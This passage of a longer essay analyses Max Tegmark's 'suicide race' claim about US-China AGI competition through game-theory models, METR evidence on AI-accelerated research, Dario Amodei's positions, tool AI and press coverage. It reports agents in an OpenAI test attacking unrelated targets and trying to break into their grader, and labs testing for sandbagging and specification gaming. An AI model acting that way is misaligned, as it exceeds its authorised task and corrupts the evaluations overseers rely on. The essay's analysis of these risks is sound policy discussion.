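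In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) tried to answer the people who most fear a Chinese victory. They accept the pro-racing assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that these same assumptions make racing dangerous, for three reasons. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. A machine able to defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. Whoever did control it could overpower the rest of their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game.

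Their argument about war is the most developed. If China can steal the American project's research, it can keep up, and America gains no lead. If it can't, it has a reason to bomb the data centres. They see only a few ways out for America, each with a problem. China might not understand what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. America might hide how close it is, but hiding so large a project would be very hard. China might think it was winning, but it would have to be close behind to think so, and that would leave America no spare time for safety.

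In the illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The printed table appears to swap the 2 and the 0, which would make cooperation best in every case, but the text makes the intended payoffs clear. With these payoffs, a state should race only if it is at least 89% sure that the other will.

In the same paper, Katzke and Futerman explain how a rational state could race despite knowing the danger. Suppose that America is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction. America then builds, because 10% is less than 20%. Katzke and Futerman contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who, discussing the fear that the first atomic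 test might burn up the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. In their example, America would hold back even without sharing Compton's view if the chance of China building superintelligence fell below 10%, and they think inspections could lower it that far.

### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

The game so far assumes that a second racer adds no risk, which favors racing. But Tegmark wrote that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and that both will then cut corners on safety. Suppose that a lone racer has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and that two racers together have a 30% chance. If its rival races, a country now gets −30 by racing and −23.5 by abstaining. If its rival abstains, it gets −6.5 by racing and 0 by abstaining. Abstaining is better whatever the rival does, so neither country needs a treaty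 or trust in the other to choose it.

This is the strongest argument for stopping alone, but it depends on the rival's victory being tolerable. If that victory is worse than −23, a country should race if its rival does, even though this doubles the risk. The argument would therefore not persuade someone who puts the rival's victory at −90.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published a decade before Tegmark's essay, models how competition could produce the extra risk. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI works with a probability of 0.8 and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it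 gets less the more hostile the teams are, down to 0 at full hostility.

Their formulas show how much the number of teams and the hostility between them matter. If two fully hostile teams don't know how capable anyone is, themselves included, and capabilities vary over the same range as safety, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%, and with two teams and half the hostility it is zero. If skill hardly matters and corner-cutting decides the race, teams drop every precaution and disaster is certain. This is a suicide race in Tegmark's literal sense, and teams can reach it by each reducing safety a little at a time in response to the others.

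These teams can be careful but they can't stay out, so the model explains why p might be high but doesn't address whether anyone should stop. In the model, knowledge of capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous because close rivals learn that they are close, which is an awkward result for people who want inspections. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both know how capable they are.

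*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which two states each choose whether to race or pause. Two of its authors, including Aguirre, work at FLI. In the game, a superintelligence built by a racing state has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one built by a pausing state has none. Depending on the payoffs, both states pause, both race, or each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. In another case, called "Subversion", the leading state pauses out of caution and the state behind it sees a chance to overtake.

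Their formulas give thresholds for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology. A joint pause is stable if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing while the other state races makes sense only if catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad. In the two-country example above, it is ten times as bad, so on this model either country should pause even if the other races.

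That result depends on the paper's definition of a pause. A state that pauses still has about an 18% chance of building superintelligence before an equally capable racer, and if it does, its machine is perfectly safe. This is closer to careful development than to the moratorium in the paper's title. In the simpler game, a country that abstains never wins, so it has less reason to abstain alone. Roussel and colleagues say that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", though they expect it to grow as governments become more worried.

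### The "suicide region"

An article on the website of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region", a phrase close to Tegmark's but used for a gloomier idea. In this region, Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. They therefore race, and accept the risk of extinction as part of competing.

The term comes from an academic paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), which derives the region from a model of investment timing. The Lowy article is probably the "policy version" mentioned in the paper's acknowledgements. Tan does not cite Tegmark.

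In the model, two players watch the value of AGI change and decide when to deploy it. The player who deploys first pays the cost of deployment and takes the prize if the system is aligned. If it isn't aligned, both players suffer the same ruin, so ruin cancels out when a player compares leading with following, as it did in the two-country game. Leading beats following once the prize, multiplied by the chance of alignment, exceeds the cost of deployment. But leading is worthwhile in itself only if this expected prize covers both the cost of deployment and the expected loss from ruin. The suicide region lies between these two thresholds.

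Suppose that the chance of alignment is 70%, deployment costs 1, ruin costs 100 and the follower gets nothing. The region then runs from a prize of about 1.4 to one of about 44. A player deploys for any prize in that range, even though it expects a net loss. If ruin costs 1,000, the upper limit rises to 430 and the lower limit stays the same. In this model, a worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which every player races at an expected loss, but doesn't slow the race.

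*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found something similar for companies. Above a critical market size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Inside Tan's region, each player would rather lead than follow but would most like nobody to deploy at all, which makes this an assurance game. Tan derives a race from these preferences by assuming that it has already started and that the rival will keep accelerating. RAND had modelled an earlier stage, when both sides can still choose. According to Tan's summary, RAND found that mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. So Tan and RAND disagree mostly about how likely the rival is to race.

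For the same reason, Tan is too quick to dismiss voluntary pauses because they leave the payoffs unchanged. An agreement in an assurance game can work by changing what each side expects. Tan partly accepts this when discussing inspections. If a country can see that its rival is years from deploying, it can wait. But a country that sees its rival about to finish might launch an unsafe system in self-defence.

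Tan would rather change the payoffs. Developers could put up a deposit that they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate, or the winner could promise the loser a share of the gains. That share would have to be about 49% with the figures above, which no government is likely to offer. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) instead proposes a voluntary scheme that would use some of the surplus from the race to pay for faster safety research until the region closes.

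Tan's analysis suggests that fear of catastrophe can make developers race harder. A developer who thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, and that reason grows with the severity of the catastrophe. If ruin counts as a loss of 100 points and the developer believes its own risk of causing it is ten percentage points lower than its rival's, the extra reason is worth 10 points, as much as the prize in the two-country game. Tan thinks Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, have all reasoned this way. A commenter on Tegmark's essay described another way that fear could speed up development. Someone who believes that a dangerous AI would stay safely in the laboratory may hurry to build one in order to study it, and will hurry more the more dangerous it sounds.

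### Stopping alone or by agreement

The line Tegmark quotes from *WarGames*, "the only winning move is not to play", is true of the two countries together whenever p is above zero, because both do better on average if neither races than if both do. For one country deciding alone, it is good advice if the rival will probably abstain too or if joining the race would add enough danger, but bad advice if the country is sure its rival will race and its own entry adds no risk.

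The reader who replied that the winning move is "agreement" was therefore closer to the truth for most values of p. This holds even at p = 1, the most extreme version of Tegmark's claim. In that case, a country whose rival is certain to race gets −100 whether it races or abstains, so it has no reason to stop alone. Abstaining is better if there is any chance that the rival will also abstain, but it saves nobody if the rival races anyway, so even this version of the claim supports an agreement.

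Two other commenters came close to this point. One wrote that China and the United States would pause if and only if each could confirm that the other was pausing. The other asked why they would need confirmation, since leaders who believed superintelligence would kill them would stop whatever China did. Leaders who believed this might indeed stop, but only because they would lose nothing by stopping.

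The game leaves out time. If the leading country stops, it may delay the catastrophe by years, and those years are worth having even if nobody finds a way to prevent it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest as a series of games between America and China, which suits the problem better than a single choice.

A commenter called Akash asked Tegmark what America should do if China's leaders really were determined to get AGI as fast as possible. Tegmark didn't answer the question, but argued, as he also did in Lisbon, that each government will restrain its own companies to protect its own power, with or without a deal. He said the two governments hadn't done so yet because their leaders "still haven't fully understood the game theory payout matrix".

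This would be a complete answer if a second racer added a lot of risk, or if each government worried only about its own companies. Otherwise it assumes that China will abstain, which is what Akash had asked him to stop assuming. Another commenter took the opposing view that if America is highly confident that China will race regardless, racing could be its best strategy even if an AI takeover is highly likely. That is correct with the payoffs used here if a second racer adds no risk, but the gain is small. At p = 0.9, America gets −90 by racing and −91 by abstaining.

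Tegmark's own essay supports a stronger reply. If American racing "virtually guarantees" Chinese racing, America can't treat China's choice as fixed. Racing at p = 0.3 then leads to −30 for certain, and America should abstain unless it is at least 81% sure that China would race even if America abstained, up from 77%. For someone who puts a Chinese victory at −90, the threshold rises much more, from 40% to 62%.

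If p is below 1/11, both sides want to cheat, so a treaty needs penalties. If p is higher, a treaty mainly has to reassure both sides. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. Aschenbrenner thought any arms control deal would be very unstable because a country could break out of it too easily. A commenter on Tegmark's essay expected dangerous systems to run on home computers within ten years, and thought enforcement would then mean confiscating them.

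Inspections don't have to be perfect, however. At p = 0.3, they only have to keep each country's estimate of the chance that the other is cheating below 77%, or below 40% if it dreads the other's victory. But both countries have to believe that p is high. If Beijing puts it at 5%, Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Knowing this, Washington will race too, even if it puts p at 30% and would much rather that nobody raced. The exception is if Washington thinks its own entry would add enough risk.

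## Why both sides would lose, and the objections

In the two-country game, the result depended almost entirely on p, the chance that superintelligence escapes control. Tegmark thinks p is high for three reasons: AI that does AI research can improve itself fast, AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it, and competition makes developers cut safety work. He also holds that an uncontrolled machine would be as bad for the country that built it as for its rival, so he sees no winner.

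His argument depends on some of these claims more than others. If nobody ever learned to control AGI, the race would end just as badly even if the companies were slow and careful. Speed and carelessness matter because they leave less time in which somebody might learn to control it.

### AI that does AI research

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to pass human level without slowing down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California sees no reason why they would slow. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI argued that within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, overtook every human player after three days of training without seeing any human games. MIRI expects something similar in other fields. Engineers can sometimes give a program ten times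 the computing power just by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of human brains.

Go is a favourable example, though, because every game has a clear winner and a program can play itself millions of times in a few days. Nobody can evaluate research ideas that quickly or easily.

The objection that nobody has seen AI improve itself in any sustained way is harder to make now than it was at the end of 2025. The nonprofit METR measures AI systems by their "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how many hours it takes a skilled person, that a system completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach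 up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

The models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research, so if people still have to supply the judgement, that research can't go much faster than they can think.

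Scores on separate tasks don't show whether a whole laboratory is moving faster. To study this, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing researchers and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

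A month earlier, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind and said that humans remained involved even as AI automated some components of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

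Both findings could be right, because the companies may use AI differently, and faster coding does little for researchers waiting for an experiment to finish. But Google's finding may already be out of date. By the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, was calling self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

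A doubled pace is still much slower than Tegmark expects, with only weeks or hours between one generation of AI and the next. Reaching that speed would require the acceleration to compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that if progress has doubled, researchers must be finding better methods two or three times as fast, because computing power also drives progress. Finding methods takes experiments as well as labour, so the labour must have become four to nine times as effective, and perhaps ten times once she allows for the easy ideas running out. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra wrote, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew a similar conclusion and saw no clear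 bottleneck.

Sceptics can use the same arithmetic, since on Cotra's figures a tenfold gain in labour only doubled progress. Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest version of such a loop, each gain in AI leads to another a tenth to a fifth as large, so all the later gains together add at most a quarter to the first. METR's estimate, published less than six weeks afterwards, implies that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by roughly 80%, which is hard to get from a loop that weak. But this doesn't refute Naam, because a burst of automation could raise the pace for a year or two and then run out.

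Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats these possibilities separately. METR's findings convinced him that AI will take over all AI research much sooner than he had thought, but only moderately raised his odds of an explosion after that. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but such a shortage could still limit progress later.

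The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He calls the promise that the models will work out the rest themselves "a rhetorical crutch". METR has since measured a faster pace at well-specified tasks, so there is now some evidence for self-improvement. But this doesn't show that language models can do everything else, and Newport could still be right that they lack something essential.

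Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubted that the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects AI to be strongly superhuman at most things soon either way. But the dispute matters to the suicide race argument, because slower progress leaves more time to work on controlling AI.

### Building AGI before anyone can control it

Tegmark thinks people are building AGI without first understanding thought, just as they built aeroplanes without first learning to build a mechanical bird. In *The Hopium Wars*, he complained that most of what companies call alignment only trains a model not to say bad things, which he compared to training a committed Nazi to keep his opinions to himself. He also expected the first AGI to be a language model combined with memory, programming tools and other systems, and he called research on controlling such hybrids "extremely primitive".

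He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for aligning or controlling such a system. If a company said it had a plan but was hiding it from competitors, he would argue that it was lying. A company that lost the race would be better off if the winner's machine was under control, so it should want everyone to have the plan.

That reasoning leaves out a good motive for secrecy, since a safety plan may also contain methods for making AI more capable. Anthropic described its redactions from METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that feared a race would have reason to keep such information to itself.

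Tegmark also asked for quantitative safety guarantees before anyone may deploy AGI, like those regulators expect for jet engines (less than one failure in a million hours) and nuclear reactors (less than one meltdown in a million years). Engineers get these figures by running many engines, or by adding up the known failure rates of a reactor's parts. Nobody can run many AGIs and count how many escape, so for now the demand amounts to a ban. Tegmark accepts that, since he wants AGI to wait for approval, as a new drug does.

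One commenter answered the challenge by disputing a paper Tegmark had cited on AI systems that deceive people. The commenter thought that only two of the paper's examples were any evidence that future AI would deceive. In the others, for example, the company hadn't tried to prevent deception, or the researchers had been testing what the model could do and not what it was inclined to do. The commenter agreed that the companies' usual method, which adjusts a model after its main training according to people's ratings of its answers, is mostly bad. The commenter thought it would be better to build those preferences into the main training, before the model is capable enough to game them. This proposal addresses one part of the problem and doesn't include a number.

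Another commenter said that people who trust a sealed laboratory would build the system there, find out how dangerous it is, try various methods of control, and put it to real work only once they felt confident. This plan depends on the laboratory staying sealed.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI failed to contain AI systems far less capable than an AGI. It was testing the hacking skills of a swarm of agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and the swarm attacked Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and they tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm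 could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He adds that milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

The laboratories' own safety reports show how hard it is to measure alignment. Google assesses Gemini 4 Argon for "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means following the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. When Google tests the model for help with weapons of mass destruction, it also has to consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming, because a good result is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test.

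METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But if Amodei is right about the Hugging Face attack, they are low partly because current systems aren't capable enough to do more damage, and that protection weakens with each new model.

Amodei's answer to Tegmark is better than the commenters'. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to picturing AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the chance depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were so simple that studying them to learn about alignment would have been like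 studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a gold mine, and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a fair criticism of any argument that treats p as a constant, including the game in which two countries face a p of 0.3 whatever they do. But Amodei doesn't give a number either. He says only that the right choices can make the risks "very small". A commenter on Tegmark's essay put Amodei's estimate of the chance of doom at 5 to 25%. Even 5% is 50,000 times one in a million, so he and Tegmark could agree on the odds and still disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence.

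### Whether competition makes developers cut corners

Tegmark supports this claim mostly by pointing out that the leading companies spend much less on control than on capability, and that members of their safety teams have resigned in protest. Both could happen at a careless company as well as at one under pressure from rivals. A documented case of that pressure would have to show that a developer took a risk because a rival was close.

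The Hugging Face attack is the closest example. Newport says OpenAI took a common kind of agent, which millions of programmers use every day with few problems, then added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many of them into a poorly contained environment. He says the company did this because it was desperate for quick progress on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone towards superintelligence. He also mentions that OpenAI was interested in a stock market listing and may have wanted a good score. His evidence about motives comes partly from unnamed sources connected to the companies, so his claim that OpenAI was reckless is better supported than his explanation of why.

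Newport blames a belief that humanity's fate depends on who wins, more than ordinary competition for customers. If Newport is right, the cause is not quite what Tegmark says it is. People who hold this belief will accept a lot of damage along the way. Warning developers about a suicide race could make this worse, because people who give that warning also say humanity's fate is at stake, although they draw the opposite conclusion about what developers should do.

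Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment are a less dramatic case. The company made them to keep information from other developers, so competition got in the way of outside scrutiny, even if the decision was defensible.

Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, going by METR's assessment, thinks it already has. METR's review found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic decides whether it has reached its own thresholds, and it earns money by carrying on. None of this proves that commercial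 pressure affected its judgement, and METR's uncertainty range extends down to 1.3 times, well short of a doubling.

Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but he objects that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top". He says many of Anthropic's recruits join because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

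There is some evidence for this. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. By mid-November OpenAI had agreed to let in four such groups, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). But the White House had been encouraging similar steps across the industry, so OpenAI may not have been following Anthropic's example. OpenAI also kept the right to remove confidential information and to ask for delays in publication.

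Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the danger but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He calls a few unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and says Anthropic is currently winning that race. Amodei concedes part of this. He wants companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and says some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government help. That supports Tegmark's remark that no player can pause alone, since even companies that wanted to slow down together might not be free to agree to do so.

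### The entente strategy and the fear of permanent dictatorship

Amodei set out the entente strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in a passage that Tegmark quotes. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use military superiority to put pressure on adversaries, and offer a share in the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. The offer would be somewhat like Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same offer.

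Every part of this plan requires the AI to obey the coalition. If its makers can't control the AI, they can't use it to threaten rivals, and it is running on their computers. Amodei and Tegmark disagree only about whether the coalition would keep control.

A few people deny that losing control would be bad. Tegmark calls them the "replacement" school. The computer scientist Richard Sutton asks why the smartest beings shouldn't become powerful, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for faster technological progress, says he has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". In their view, both countries might lose the race and still leave the world better off. Tegmark replied that all of humanity should decide its own future, and predicted that the result of a global referendum would disappoint the school.

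Far more people worry that a dictatorship might win and keep control. The commenter who gave Amodei's chance of doom as 5 to 25% guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50 to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs could accept everything Tegmark says about uncontrolled machines and still think democracies should race.

Whether to race depends on how much racing changes the chances of permanent dictatorship and extinction, not just on which is more likely. Suppose racing would cut the chance of permanent dictatorship from 60% to 30% but raise the chance of extinction from 5% to 20%. Racing then makes sense only if permanent dictatorship is more than half as bad as extinction. Some people would say it is, and others would say it isn't, because even a very long dictatorship leaves people alive who could overthrow it.

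Tegmark insisted on a convincing plan for control. He also argued that if both countries stuck to AI they could control, each would end up much richer than it could by conquering the other. That argument won't persuade someone who thinks China will build superintelligence anyway and has a fair chance of controlling it.

### Amodei's warnings about China and about AI

By September 2026 Amodei had moved some way towards Tegmark. *We Must Pace the Frontier* says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

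In the same essay, Amodei warns against letting China get ahead. He argues that developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If China took the lead, he writes, those projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

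Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks these warnings contradict each other. Amodei warns that AI in general may escape human control and threaten humanity, but when he discusses China, Bauschard writes, the same systems become "obedient instruments of familiar nation-states". Bauschard also asks what a lead in AI consists of. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, and drones need minerals, engineers and supply chains as well as software. If AI becomes powerful enough to make all of that irrelevant, he asks why we should assume that America will still control it.

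The charge of contradiction is a little unfair to Amodei, who mentions both dangers in the passage about China. He can consistently fear that a Chinese superintelligence might escape control and that it might obey and win a war. The weak point in his argument is the contrast between reckless Chinese projects and careful American ones. The most serious incident he describes happened at an American company, and he warns against treating it as the failure of one company. If American projects are no more careful than Chinese ones, an American lead doesn't protect anyone from losing control, though a Chinese lead would still be bad for democracies.

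His timetable is also awkward, because he wants an extra year or two for alignment research but would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead. If that lead is under a year, they can't give him that time without an agreement that includes China. His plan may therefore depend most on such an agreement, which he expects to be the hardest step.

Others thought even this much caution went too far. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) raised the "But China" objection against a man who had himself relied on it for much of his own case.

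In November Amodei outlined legislation that included "speed limits" to prevent full self-improvement. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and partly because he believes people can build it safely. He added in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. So Amodei now accepts most of what Tegmark says about speed and competition, but his case for carrying on depends on his being right about alignment.

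### Tool AI

Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars, personal tutoring and the research tools that had just led to a Nobel Prize. National safety standards would be light for low-risk tools and strict for dangerous ones, much as hammers and fentanyl are already treated differently. Companies could sell AGI once they had shown that they could control it, and the enormous profits would give them a strong reason to work out how.

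He thinks tool AI can deliver almost everything people now hope to get from AI, so they would lose little by waiting another couple of decades for AGI. Amodei would probably expect a larger loss. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If tool AI could produce the same cures as quickly, few people would die because of the delay, but neither of them can yet show whether it could.

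A more basic problem is that tool AI is controllable by definition, and the definition doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular system is a tool. Tegmark writes that today's military AI is tool AI "because military leadership does not want to lose control of its technology", but OpenAI presumably didn't want to lose control of its agents either. If Newport is right that those agents were a common kind with some features added and restrictions removed, the same technology can be a tool in one setting and not in another.

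Tegmark can answer that the definition is a standard for developers to meet, like the one for new medicines. "Tool AI" would then mean AI shown to meet that standard, and any doubt about whether a system is controllable would count against its developer. That is a reasonable policy, but it requires a trustworthy test of controllability, and if such a test existed, much of the alignment problem would already be solved.

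Even with a reliable test, regulators who checked only whether people could control each tool might approve every step towards a machine that nobody could control. A programming assistant that does exactly what its users ask, and that they can switch off at any moment, meets Tegmark's definition of a tool. If METR is right, AI has already helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic by speeding up research, and controllable AI can do that. Tegmark would extend the rules to the development of potentially uncontrollable AGI, but regulators would then have to recognise such a project while all its parts were still tools. Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improvement deals with this problem more directly, because it restricts what developers do with their tools.

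## How journalists quoted, softened or dismissed the phrase

Tegmark's argument takes several steps, and most news stories have room for only one or two. Between 2023 and 2025, journalists handled "suicide race" in five ways. Some quoted it with the contrast to an arms race, some quoted only the two words, and some paraphrased it as an arms race. Others wrote about a different theme from the same speech or article, and others dismissed the danger the phrase describes. The examples are a selected sample, so they show how each treatment affects the argument but not how common it was.

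Tegmark often made his case without the phrase, so a journalist who left it out may have accurately reported what he said that day rather than softened it.

### Full quotations

Several news organisations covered Tegmark's visit to the Web Summit in November 2024, and the organisers published what he said on the opening night, so the reports are easy to compare with his words. He contrasted a suicide race with an arms race, reasoning that whoever got AGI first would lose control and "ruin it for everyone".

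In 2024, the Malaysian newspaper Malay Mail carried a story by the French news agency AFP, *Pharrell Williams, AI expert Max Tegmark kick off Web Summit in Lisbon*. AFP explained that Tegmark was criticising a narrative about great powers competing to dominate AI, and quoted him as saying: "It's not an arms race between the US and China, it's a suicide race." It left out the rest of his remark, which gave the reason. Readers could partly infer it, since AFP had just described AGI as able to dominate humans and reported his view that humanity was doomed without stiff regulation. The headline named Pharrell Williams first and reduced Tegmark's message to a call for "AI regulation".

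Tegmark gave his own talk the next day. *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024), from Nextgov, an American site about government technology, quoted him as saying, "This AGI race isn't an arms race; it's a suicide race." It also included the line from *WarGames*, his claim that no government has an incentive to build a machine that takes away its power, and a technical proposal. People would specify what a tool should do, and a powerful AI that nobody trusts would write the tool along with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification. Checking such a proof is much easier than finding it, so people could use the tool without understanding how the AI made it.

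This article gives nearly the whole argument but includes no independent critic of it. It presents objections only as things that "critics may argue" or "optimists may claim", and follows each with Tegmark's answer. It also leaves unchallenged his statement that there is no evidence anyone could control AGI.

CNBC interviewed Tegmark the same month. Its story, which Newsio reposted, includes both halves of the contrast right after his reason, that people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. But the headline was about China "beating the U.S. but keeping the tech from threatening Beijing's rule". In the opening sentence, CNBC wrote that China's race for AGI may put it ahead of America but could also weaken the Communist Party's hold on the country, a view it attributed to Tegmark.

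The phrase "suicide race" conveys only half of Tegmark's view. He also told CNBC that China has little incentive to build AGI, because the party would lose control to the machine. A government that had lost control of its own country would not be ahead of anyone. CNBC's opening instead presented AGI as a trade-off for Beijing between a potential gain and a political risk. OODA Loop, a site that publishes short news briefs, repeated this framing by reprinting CNBC's headline and opening. CNBC also wrote in the opening that Tegmark calls the "narrative" of a US-China battle a suicide race, but he thinks the race itself is suicidal and the narrative is wrong.

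Further down, CNBC included a second opinion, which AFP and Nextgov had not done. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said she "would not count on China to limit its own AI capabilities" out of fear for party rule. She said similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it may do at home.

This is a serious objection to Tegmark's forecast that Beijing will restrain its own companies. It is a weaker objection to the phrase "suicide race", because a government can restrict what an AGI does at home only if the AGI obeys, and Tegmark denies that it would. The internet had no goals of its own for the party to overrule. Still, Beijing may well reason as Schaefer expects, and then it would race whether or not Tegmark is right that an AGI would disobey.

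### Short quotations without the contrast

"Suicide race" was meant to replace "arms race". If a journalist quotes it alone, readers may take it as a colourful way of saying that the race is very dangerous, and miss the claim that no one can win it.

Web Summit headlined its own account of the opening night with a prediction that the US and China would intervene to halt the "suicide race" of AGI. The first sentence gave the reason, that whoever gets AGI first will lose control, but Tegmark's contrast appeared only further down. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, heard both but neither challenged the claim nor followed it up. He next asked Thomas Wolf what Hugging Face was doing to keep its tools from autocratic countries. That question makes most sense if the danger is a rival getting hold of the technology, a view Tegmark had just rejected.

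The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck received the phrase more warmly in late 2025, after signing the Statement on Superintelligence. His company, Blaze Media, wrote up his interview with Tegmark in *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity*, which quotes only the words "suicide race". Tegmark uses them in reply to the argument that America has to keep going because of China, and the article explains that humans would "become slaves to a digital master".

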